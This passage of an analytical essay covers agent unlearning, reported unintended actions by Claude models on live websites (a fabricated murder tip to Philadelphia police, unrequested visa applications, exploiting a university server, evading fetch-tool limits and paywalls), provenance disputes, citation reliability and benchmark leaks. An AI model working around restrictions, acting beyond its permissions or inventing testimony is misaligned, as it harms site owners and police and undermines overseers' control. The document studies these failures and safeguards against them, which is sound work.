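KL minimization resembles gradient difference, but it protects retained knowledge by keeping the model's token probabilities on the retain set close to the original ones. It produced the most forgetting when the weights were tested alone but the least in the complete agent. That agent called the search tool for only one of the 200 questions about forgotten authors, so it must have recovered the facts mainly from the memory. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, only the highest figure in each row counts, so a developer who tested only the weights would have picked the wrong method.

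Clearing the memory as well may not be enough. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a loop called backflow, in which an agent recalls a deleted fact from its weights and writes it back into its notes. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reviews a method, tested on medical questions, that changes the weights and the memory together. After the deletion, the memory returned none of the targeted notes, but the model still answered 73% of the questions about them correctly.

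### Whom a refusal to look protects

All this assumes that an agent should avoid finding a forgotten fact. In Chen and colleagues' scenario, the opponent is the deployer, who chooses the prompts and tools and wants the fact. But a deployer who controls the search tool can read its results directly. The page with Stephen King's birthplace reaches the deployer's software before it reaches the model, so the model can't hide the birthplace from the deployer by refusing to repeat it. A refusal can matter only if the model adds something beyond what is on the page, or if the person asking doesn't control the tool.

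Refusing to answer protects very little in copyright cases. One of the book questions is what Harry Potter put in his mouth before he waded into a lake, and an agent found the answer, "gillyweed", in the local copy of the books. A one-word answer seems very unlikely to infringe J. K. Rowling's copyright. If anything in this setup infringes it, it is the full text in the deployer's database, which stays there whether or not the model searches it. If the deployer has a licence for the books, the refusal blocks a use the publisher has already sold. An agent that copies out whole pages is a problem, but a filter that compares the answer with the fetched text can catch that and still allow "gillyweed".

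Chen and colleagues count fetching a fact and naming its source as a failure only when some requirement forbids the model to disclose the fact, wherever it comes from. Peng and colleagues instead want a model to stop recalling protected material but still use it when a user supplies it, for instance when people ask about their own records. They added a term to the unlearning loss that keeps the model's answers close to its original ones whenever the fact is in the context. Averaged over three methods on Qwen3-8B, this raised the score for using supplied facts from 0.62 to 0.97 out of 1, and the models recalled hardly any more of the material when it was not supplied. Peng and colleagues' aim is more sensible for most copyright and privacy requests, since the complaint is about what the developer stored.

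Refusal is easier to justify when it protects privacy. Most people who use an agent don't control its tools, and an agent can gather someone's scattered details with far less effort than a person could. European law already recognises the value of making information harder to find. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove certain results from its European search pages, although the information could stay in storage. An agent that won't look up Mia Müller's home address would similarly protect her from a casual user.

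Training is a poor way to get this protection, though. In the second stage, the scoring model needs the correct answer to each question to recognise a leak, so the developer would have to keep Müller's address on file and train on questions about it. The refusal might also draw attention to her. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, make this point about chemistry, where a malicious user can learn from refusals which recipes are worth pursuing. Likewise, someone could try a list of names and note which ones the agent avoids. Müller herself may also need the search, because she has to find out that the sports club's old page is still up before she can get the club to take it down.

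The argument for refusing is strongest for hazardous biology, where a model that explains and combines public papers may give a deployer help that the papers alone don't. Unlearning alone can't withhold that help. Shumailov and colleagues note that a model which has perfectly forgotten what a tiger is can still reason about one if a user describes a big, striped cat, so they conclude that developers must also filter requests and answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could use a fact missing from that data once it was in the context. But Chen and colleagues tested their training only on celebrities and a children's book, so nobody knows whether it would stop someone who is seeking a pathogen.

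### Lawful questions and false answers

Chen and colleagues' experiment rewards an agent for not answering questions such as where Stephen King was born, even though anyone may ask them. The researchers measured the harm to related facts and to general tool use, but not the harm to a student or journalist who asks a lawful question about a person the agent was made to forget, because the benchmark counts each unanswered question as a success.

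A false answer does more harm than an open refusal. A user told that a rule prevents the search can look elsewhere, but one told that Ramsey Campbell wrote Lovecraft's stories has no reason to. In the reward table, a refusal and an uninformative answer score the same, and on the benchmark a wrong name gets full marks. A developer who used this method would at least need to penalise false answers.

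A model also can't adjust its refusals to the person asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) observes that a model infers the context of a request from what the user writes, and that the user can make this up. A burglar can claim to be Mia Müller, but the company that runs the agent can check whether the request comes from her account.

### Blocking the search outside the model

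Most of these problems are smaller if software outside the model does the blocking. A rule can stop the agent from opening the sports club's page, reject a query that combines Müller's name with "address", or delete the address from a fetched page before the text enters the context. The company can add the rule the day Müller complains and remove it if the complaint was mistaken. It can also exempt Müller's own account or a licensed publisher, and have the agent tell the user that a rule applied.

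Xu and colleagues describe ToolDelete, a method that trains a model to forget how to use certain tools. In one test, performance on tasks that needed the deleted tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, with almost no effect on the other tools. That is good selective training, but a deployer can stop every call to a tool with a rule that withdraws permission for it, without changing the weights.

Each kind of rule has gaps. Blocking a page leaves copies available on other sites and hides everything else on the page, such as the club's opening hours. A query filter will miss a user who asks who the club's treasurer was and then, in a separate search, where that person lives. Checking the fetched text for the address catches both cases, but it again requires a stored copy or fingerprint and will miss an address written in an unusual form. These checks suit a few specific strings but not a whole subject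 like virology.

Whoever runs the agent has to install the rules, and the developer of a downloaded model can't make anyone do so. This is the best argument for Chen and colleagues' approach, because trained behaviour stays with the weights when they leave the developer's servers. But the training will mostly restrain deployers who never meant to get around it. One added sentence weakened it, and a deployer can also train the model further or give the search results to another model. For celebrities and novels, such limited protection isn't worth the wrong answers. It might be worth them for dangerous biology, if someone shows that the training works there. Chen and colleagues suggest combining it with access controls on the tools.

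## Unwanted actions on live websites

An agent that can open web pages in a browser can usually fill in the forms on them. If it submits one by mistake, the website's owner has to deal with the submission. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes several such mistakes by the company's Claude models.

### What Anthropic searched and found

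In July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts, the records of what a model did in each test run. It started with cybersecurity tests, in which a model attacks a practice system and should have no internet connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. The company later found a fourth case in transcripts the scan had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious.

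The October report covers milder cases. Most of them come from tests that Anthropic had connected to the internet on purpose, as Park (2026), in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, explains. Nobody can easily build a realistic copy of the web for a task such as finding an obscure fact, so AI companies run public search benchmarks on the live internet, and a company that does otherwise can't compare its scores with theirs. Anthropic sorted the cases into four kinds:

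| What Claude did | Example | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on someone else's server through a software flaw | A university's server, during a scientific analysis | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 |
| Submitted a sensitive form | A police department's tip form | Haiku 4.5, an unreleased research model |
| Reached data reserved for people with an access token or a paid account | A local government's map site | Mythos 5 |
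| Got around a limit in its own fetch tool | A link-shortening service | Opus 5, Mythos 5 and others |

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it did not name most of the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not disclose how many incidents it found or in what share of runs they occurred. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), and that these actions affected real people and organisations. The test was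 a hacking exercise with the model's cyber safeguards off, so this rate is weak evidence of how often an agent filling in forms would take unwanted actions.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the October cases minimal. That seems fair, though luck played a part. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that tests had sent 20 visa applications through the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them when the problem was discovered.

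Most of the cases are examples of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Park describes a likely cause. Models learn many skills by trial and error, with rewards for success, and if training accidentally rewards a workaround, the model may try workarounds elsewhere. The habit is then in the weights, although the harm comes through the tools. Data filtering wouldn't remove the habit, because the model didn't learn it from any particular document. Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

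### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police ask for information about open cases. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and destructive submissions, but left it free to submit forms.

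The model filled in the tip form as if it were a witness. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," although the page contained no description of a suspect. It then submitted the form.

The model had to make up a task for the page, which included an invitation to send a tip. No restriction blocked the model, so this doesn't look like persistence, and training Claude to stop when it gets stuck might do nothing to prevent a repeat.

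Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) supply most of the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | The test sends the model to a page about a real murder | Drawing the random pages from a list that someone had checked |
| July 18, about 11:30 p.m. | The model submits the false tip | A read-only browser, a person's approval, or a classifier that checks tool calls |
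| After the submission | The website stores the tip, but the notification goes to spam | The spam filter did help |
| Until September 28 | Nobody notices | An automatic alert whenever a test submits a form |
| September 28 | Anthropic finds the tip in its test logs | – |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | A duty to report immediately |
| October 9 | Anthropic and the police make the incident public | – |

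An output filter would have been too late, because the tip was in the police department's records before the model could report that it had finished. A filter on the tool call would have been in time, but it would have had to recognise the tip as false, and a real witness might have written the same words. The tip was false because a language model can't have seen anyone on a street in Philadelphia. A rule that test agents may not submit anything to the police is simpler and more reliable than a classifier that judges each tip.

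The spam filter kept the tip from reaching investigators, but relying on spam filters to stop false tips would be a mistake. Police want convincing tips from witnesses to get through, and a better-written false tip might well get through too.

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The delay was actually 81 days, since Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) described the government's response on the day the report came out. According to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026), a White House task force demanded that AI companies immediately disclose unauthorised actions by their agents and called this "not optional". In the Philadelphia case, such a rule could have shortened the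 delay by at most nine days. The other 72 days passed because nobody had examined a log that Anthropic already had.

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The AI Security Institute no longer enables live access as standard in its cyber tests either. Without live access, a model can't send a form to the police during a test, but Anthropic also can't run the realistic search tests that the access was for. The restriction doesn't cover customers' agents, which still work on the live web.

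### Read-only access and lists of allowed sites

A read-only tool permission is less drastic than cutting the connection, since it lets an agent open pages but not change anything on them. A browser normally sends one type of request to load a page and usually another to submit a form. Software between the agent and the internet can allow the first type and block the second, whatever the model writes. Such a rule would very probably have stopped both the police tip and the visa applications.

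It would help less in the other cases. An agent that gets data without paying the fee is only reading. Some servers also act on information in a page's address, so a request that looks like a harmless visit can trigger an action.

A read-only agent can't book a table, buy a train ticket or log in, and on some sites it can't use the search box, which is technically a form. The tests of information-flow control on the AgentDojo benchmark give some idea of how much a restriction can limit an agent, since an ordinary agent completed 84% of its tasks without checks and 42% with them. Those checks blocked actions with consequences only when untrusted text had influenced them or when they would have sent data to the wrong people. A read-only rule is stricter because it blocks such actions regardless of what the agent has read.

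A list of allowed sites restricts where an agent can go. It works well for a company agent that needs only a supplier's catalogue and a delivery service, but poorly for open-ended search, where the page with the answer may not be on the list. The software also has to check where a request ends up, not just the address the agent gave, because a shortened link hides its destination.

A plain list also doesn't distinguish between reading a site and acting on it. An agent that helps a traveller may need to read the State Department's visa rules, but that doesn't justify letting it file an application. It would often make more sense to let an agent read most of the web but submit forms only on a short list of sites. Under that rule, a test agent visiting random pages would not have been allowed to submit any forms.

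### Asking a person first

Many useful tasks end with a step that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or filing an application. Software can pause the agent before that step and show a person exactly what the agent is about to send. Almost anyone who was shown the Philadelphia tip and knew that a language model had written it would have rejected it.

The developer has to decide which steps need approval. This is fairly easy for a tool with one function, such as sending an email. It is harder on an unfamiliar website, where a button marked "Continue" might save a draft or submit the whole application, and the agent may not be able to determine which. An agent that asks for approval before pressing every button is hardly worth using.

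Approval also takes time. Anthropic runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times, according to Park. If 1,000 runs each produced one form and a person spent ten seconds on each, checking them would take almost three hours. A person would also have had to be available at 11:30 at night, when the tip was submitted.

People also get used to clicking "yes", a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. Most of those requests were probably fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users had stopped reading. But it is hard to stay alert when you approve about 13 requests for every one you reject. Asking less often helps. In Anthropic's own use, confining Claude Code to certain files and network connections cut requests by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about steps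 that could do little damage.

A classifier can also reduce how many decisions people have to make. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that watches test runs for attempts to break out of the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. As described, this classifier would probably have missed the police tip, because the model was supposed to be online and didn't break out of anything.

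According to Rijo, Anthropic reported by October that its new tooling blocked every case in its report. Any such tool should pass that test. The company already knew about these cases, so the result doesn't show how many unfamiliar ones the tooling would miss. It also doesn't show how often the tooling would interrupt an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

### Practice websites that lead to real ones

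A developer can also test an agent on a simulated website. On a copy of the Philadelphia page, the model could have submitted false tips without any reaching the police, and Anthropic would still have learned about its behaviour. But someone has to build each copy and keep it similar to the original, which is manageable for one form but not for a test that involves searching the whole web.

The visa applications show how a simulation can fail. Cross reports that the agents submitted them after practice environments had failed to load. With no other connection, the agents would only have failed the task, but they could reach the real State Department site, so they used that instead.

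In the more serious incidents from Anthropic's September assessment, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the test and left it connected. This may be more dangerous than a test known to be live, because a model that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to hold back, and the people running the test have less reason to watch it. A simulated website therefore needs a separate network block, and someone has to check that the block works before the test begins.

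Park reports that Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might also have prevented some of the failures, if they had specified the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. But the company expects ordinary users to give agents vague tasks every day, so it doesn't rely on instructions alone.

### When the user agrees and the website refuses

All these permissions come from the developer or the person who runs the agent, but the website's owner may disagree. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, and sued in November 2025 (Amazon v. Perplexity).

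Amazon argues that customers can't give another company's software permission to enter Amazon's servers. It also accused Perplexity of disguising the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser. Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016) supports Amazon. In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that users' permission was not enough once Facebook had told a company to stay off its site. Perplexity argues that the assistant works for the user and should be allowed to do what the user is allowed to do.

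A lower court sided with Amazon and banned Perplexity's shopping agent from the site while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on August 4, 2026. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed with its claim that the agent had "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). In their view, the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). They added that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

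Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless". On September 10 the court left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit isn't over, so Amazon could still win.

The ruling concerns a temporary ban under hacking laws, which is too narrow to support Rijo's conclusion that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar agent traffic. It doesn't oblige Amazon to serve the assistant, and a website can still try to block agents by technical means. But it does strengthen the argument that a visit made for a user is the user's own visit. OpenAI also relies on this argument when it exempts such visits from crawler opt-outs.

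Perplexity has the better argument when a customer asks for a kettle and the assistant buys that kettle. The customer could have placed the same order by hand, and Amazon gets paid either way. Perplexity's argument is much weaker for most of what Anthropic found. A user who has to pay a fee for a state agency's data can't authorise an agent to skip the fee. In Philadelphia, nobody had asked for a tip, so the agent had no user's permission to rely on.

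Amazon's complaint about the disguise matters more for cases like that one. A police department has good reason to accept anonymous tips from people and refuse them from software, but it can apply that rule only if it can tell the two apart. If agents had to identify themselves to every site they visit, the department could have blocked Claude from using the tip form, even though Anthropic's instructions had not.

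## Tracing an answer to its source

Anthropic's test log recorded exactly what Claude had sent to the Philadelphia police, but nobody looked at the log for 72 days. Logs are less useful when people disagree about where a model got an idea. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses. A biologist in Copenhagen replied that his team had known about it for more than a year and had shared unpublished work with Claude.

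### One enzyme system, two claims

The system is in the DNA of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene beside it, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic, which found the system, named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Nobody knows yet what ART does, or whether it can edit anything.

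*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists gave agents running Claude Mythos 5 a single brief to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and ran each task, another reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, they scored 3,564 candidate partner families and filed 19 reports for people to read. One agent found ART on a side path. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It then worked out how many repeats there were, checked whether they matched any known system, and looked for earlier papers about them. Only after that did it file a report.

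Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, first came across the enzymes in 2022, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). His team nicknamed them "jumbotrons" and published nothing about them, but regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre told The New York Times he was concerned that "this information was used to train future versions of the models". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he later told CNN Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as his team's. He doesn't allege deliberate copying and says he can't demonstrate it. He finds it more plausible that the search relied on more human direction and existing knowledge than "autonomous discovery" implies. He has nevertheless stopped using Claude, according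 to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

Anthropic answered that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". It added that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biologists have no access to them. The remark about published work doesn't contradict Mestre, whose team had published nothing. On October 11, Anthropic's paper appeared on bioRxiv, a server for biology papers not yet reviewed. By mid-October, neither side had released a record that would settle the dispute, and no outsider could compare the team's drafts with the paper.

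### Four routes to the same repeats

Claude could have arrived at the repeats in several ways, and most of the relevant records belong to Anthropic:

| Route | Records that would help | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the team's chats | The account's privacy settings; an inventory of Mythos 5's training data | Mestre; Anthropic |
| Fetching the team's material | Tool logs of all 949 sessions | Anthropic |
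| Guidance by people | The full brief, any trial runs, the scientists' messages | Anthropic |
| Independent discovery | The trajectory of the agent that noticed the repeats; reruns with an older model | Anthropic |

Anthropic's terms would have allowed training on some chats. Since the autumn of 2025, Anthropic has let people on its Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether it may train on their new and resumed conversations, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Business accounts are exempt. Recul reports that Mestre kept dissertation drafts and analyses in a private account, so his setting matters. ConductAtlas, a third-party record of company policies, notes that Anthropic may train on conversations flagged for safety review even if the user has refused, and a safety classifier might well flag a conversation about viral DNA.

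None of this is evidence that Anthropic did use the chats, and the company denies it outright. To check the denial, someone would have to examine Mythos 5's training data, and could begin by searching it for "jumbotron" near "reverse transcriptase". A match in one of the team's chats would show that its findings had reached the model. Finding no match would be weaker evidence that they hadn't, since the drafts may have used other names. The two sides could also run an extraction test. The team would supply passages it had shown to Claude and similar ones it had not, and Anthropic would measure the probability Mythos 5 assigns to each with its tools off. This test could still miss a fact the model had learned without memorizing the wording.

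Fetching is the easiest route to check. The team had published nothing, so there was probably little to find, though a conference abstract or a shared code file might have been enough to suggest the idea. The agent that noticed the repeats searched the literature only afterwards, so that search can't have given it the idea. But agents opened tasks for one another and could have passed on a hint, so the logs of all the sessions matter.

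People gave some guidance. Anthropic's announcement described its scientists' involvement as only "the initial prompt and the lab work", but its technical report also describes a later phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". The agents had already noticed the repeats in an earlier phase that ran "without human intervention". Still, somebody chose to look for reverse transcriptases. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems are good at grunt work under expert direction, and that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. If the initial prompt mentioned repeats beside the enzyme, the discovery would look much less like Claude's own.

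The best evidence for independent discovery comes from one of Anthropic's critics. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems." If several laboratories have noticed the repeats, anyone who examines the right stretch of DNA can probably see them without a leak. The agent's remark that it saw the pattern "by eye" is weaker evidence, because a model with a hint in its weights could have written it too. Anthropic could test this by giving the brief to a Claude model that finished training before the team shared its findings. If that model found ART, the chats would not have been necessary, but a failure would be inconclusive because the model might be less capable.

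On the public evidence, Claude most likely found the repeats without drawing on the team's chats, in a place where experts had told it to look. Mestre prefers a similar explanation. If Claude did find them this way, his team would still have a good claim to have seen them first.

### What a tool log leaves out

A complete tool log can rule out a page the agent never opened, but it can't show whether an answer used a page the agent did open. The log also doesn't record recall, so an agent that reasoned its way to the repeats could have the same log as one that remembered them from training. Switching the tool off, as in the comparison of Cohere's answers with and without RAG, shows what the tool contributes overall, but not where a particular sentence in an answer came from.

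Citations appear to fill this gap. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether they do by changing a fact in the pages a model had retrieved. If the pages said that a bridge opened in 1931, for example, the researchers would change the year to 1958 wherever it appeared and ask the question again. A model that answers 1958 has used the pages, and one that still answers 1931 has used its memory. The researchers discarded answers that gave neither value or both.

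Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory, depending on the model. The lowest rate belonged to a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights and the highest to Llama-3.1-8B. Within the Qwen family, larger models relied on memory more. The rate also depended on how far the researchers moved the date:

| Change in the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
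| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model has more reason to distrust a page that is wrong by 150 years than one with a small error, so the test causes some of the reliance on memory that it measures. The figures for small changes are therefore the better guide to ordinary use. An early version of the test changed the text of each page but not its title, an error that roughly doubled the rates until the researchers corrected it.

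Among the four models with at least 3 billion weights, 89–100% of the remembered answers came with a citation, about the same share as answers taken from the pages. Those citations had to be wrong, because the researchers had removed the remembered value from every page. A reader who followed one would notice the mismatch. In ordinary use, the page usually agrees with the model's memory, so the citation looks correct even if the model never used the page.

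Automatic checking didn't help. The usual method has a second model judge whether the cited page supports the sentence. Abbas and colleagues measured how often such a checker rated an answer taken from the pages above a remembered one, where chance would be 50%. For Qwen2.5-7B the rate was 53%, with a margin of error that included 50%. On average, the checker rated the remembered answers as better supported, although none of the pages they cited contained the date in the answer.

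Comparing probabilities worked better. The researchers measured how likely the model was to produce the disputed word with the pages in its context and without them:

log p(word | question, pages) − log p(word | question)

If the model already finds "1931" very likely without the pages, it probably knew the date. This method scored 79% on average on the same scale, which is too low to act on because remembered answers are rare. Suppose a detector of about this quality catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 25% of the others. If 82 answers in 1,000 come from memory, it flags 57 of those and about 230 others, so four flags in five are wrong. A model can also know a date and still copy it from the page. Abbas and colleagues point out that the method measures what the model knew, not what it used.

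More encouragingly, in about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the changed value and the one it remembered, and objected that the source seemed wrong. The smaller models almost never did this. Such an answer shows the reader where both values came from without a detector.

A citation can also point to the wrong page even when the right one is in the context. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) describe a model that correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then copied four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead.

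In three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9–15% of the model's citations followed the planted words in this way, compared with 3% in a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. The agents' citations were no more reliable than the original model's, and one agent's were slightly less so. This is to be expected, since the reward never depended on the citation. The experiment would have detected a change of about seven percentage points, but it may have missed a smaller improvement.

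All of these models are small compared with the ones behind commercial chatbots, so the rates may not apply to larger models. Citations are still difficult to use as evidence of where a larger model got its answer, because a model can produce a correct answer and a plausible link by separate means. In the enzyme dispute, the literature cited in the agent's report therefore can't establish where the agent got its idea.

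### Searching the training data

If an answer came from the weights, investigators have to look for its source in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches trillions of tokens of a model's training data for text that matches parts of its answer word for word.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates the steps with an answer about the singer Celine Dion. The software splits the answer into tokens. Starting from each word in turn, it looks for the longest run of tokens that appears in the training data. It adjusts the ends of each run to avoid splitting a word, then drops any run that lies inside a longer one. The remaining runs in the example include "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and one that begins with Charlemagne, the Quebec town where Dion was born. The user can then open training documents that contain these runs.

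Reading through the whole collection for every word would take far too long, so the software uses a suffix array. This is a list of every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. To look up a phrase, the program opens the list in the middle, determines which half the phrase belongs in, and repeats. Each step halves the list, so a trillion positions take about

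log₂(10¹²) ≈ 40

steps. The entries next to the place where the phrase belongs share the longest opening with it.

A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model took them from the document on the screen. Another run in the example, "performing at a young age and gained", could come from many different biographies, or from the model's general knowledge of how biographies are written. The method also misses anything the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that the method did poorly on longer pieces of code with renamed variables, because each new name interrupts the match.

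Other methods try to measure cause instead of matching words. *TRAK* (2023) estimates which training examples led a model to give an answer. To test it, the researchers trained a model further on a set of abstracts, picked out the facts it got right only afterwards, and checked whether the method could find the abstracts that stated them. Estimating cause comes closer to what a court or a biologist wants to know, but the method only ranks likely sources and doesn't prove which one led to the answer.

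All of these methods need the training data. OLMoTrace exists because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the data behind its OLMo models. Anthropic does not publish the data behind Claude, so Mestre can't run such a search on Mythos 5. Publishing that data would create problems because it contains copyrighted books and private addresses. An independent auditor could run the search inside the company and report only the matches. That would be well worth doing in the enzyme dispute, although a search for matching words could miss an idea the model had rephrased.

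### Test answers, memorized or looked up

People who test AI models face a similar question whenever a score looks too good. Benchmark questions and answers are often available online, so a model may have memorized them in training, or an agent may find them during the test.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of memorization by testing models on more than 1,000 new problems, written by people in the style of GSM8K, a widely used public benchmark. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to have larger drops in accuracy, which suggests that they had memorized some of that text.

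*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) examined agents that could find answers online while taking three well-known benchmarks. On about 3% of the questions, the agents found the dataset with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the leak added less than half a point to the total score (0.03 × 15 = 0.45). A leak would matter more if a benchmark's answers had spread widely or if two models' scores were very close.

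A leak doesn't have to include the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels. An agent may see a web address that reveals the benchmark's name or a question's number, find material about the question, or find the question together with its answer. An agent can learn from a web address alone that it is taking a test and where to look next.

Evaluators detect and block the two kinds of leak differently:

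| | Memorized in training | Found during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting it | Compare scores on old and new questions; measure how probable the model finds the old text | Search the tool log for the benchmark's name, questions and answers; rerun with the site blocked |
| Preventing it | Keep the questions secret; filter them out of the training data | Block sites that host them; let the agent search only a fixed set of pages |
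| Repairing the result | Write new questions | Discard the affected runs and repeat them |

Tool logs are much better evidence here than in the enzyme dispute, because an evaluator knows exactly which text should not appear in them. But an agent with a clean log may still have memorized the answers. Each search also sends part of a secret question to an outside company, and if that text later gets into training data, the next model may memorize it.

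### What it costs to keep the records

Chatbot logs can serve as evidence only if someone keeps them, but they contain a lot of private information. In May 2025, in a lawsuit by The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The publishers feared losing evidence that people had used the chatbot to read their articles, but the order also covered conversations about illnesses and divorces that users believed they had erased.

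District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection in June 2025. In October, Wang ended the general duty to save new chats, effective September 26, but OpenAI had to keep the chats it had already saved and continue saving those from certain accounts the publishers had identified. Wang then ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. These are apparently the logs in which OpenAI later counted 24 verbatim reproductions. That sample was enough to dispute how often ChatGPT copies articles, which suggests that the court could have ordered a sample from the start without making OpenAI save everyone else's chats. Removing names protects privacy less than it used to, since agents can now identify some people from what they write.

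Logs are also useful only if someone examines them, which is expensive. OpenAI is reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended actions by its agents at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny. A company can reduce the cost by checking the riskiest tool calls as they happen, and by storing page addresses and fingerprints for longer than the full text.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection laws, require otherwise. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027, for systems in listed fields such as hiring and policing, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The list does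 not include enzyme searches, and an event log would not record what a model recalled anyway.

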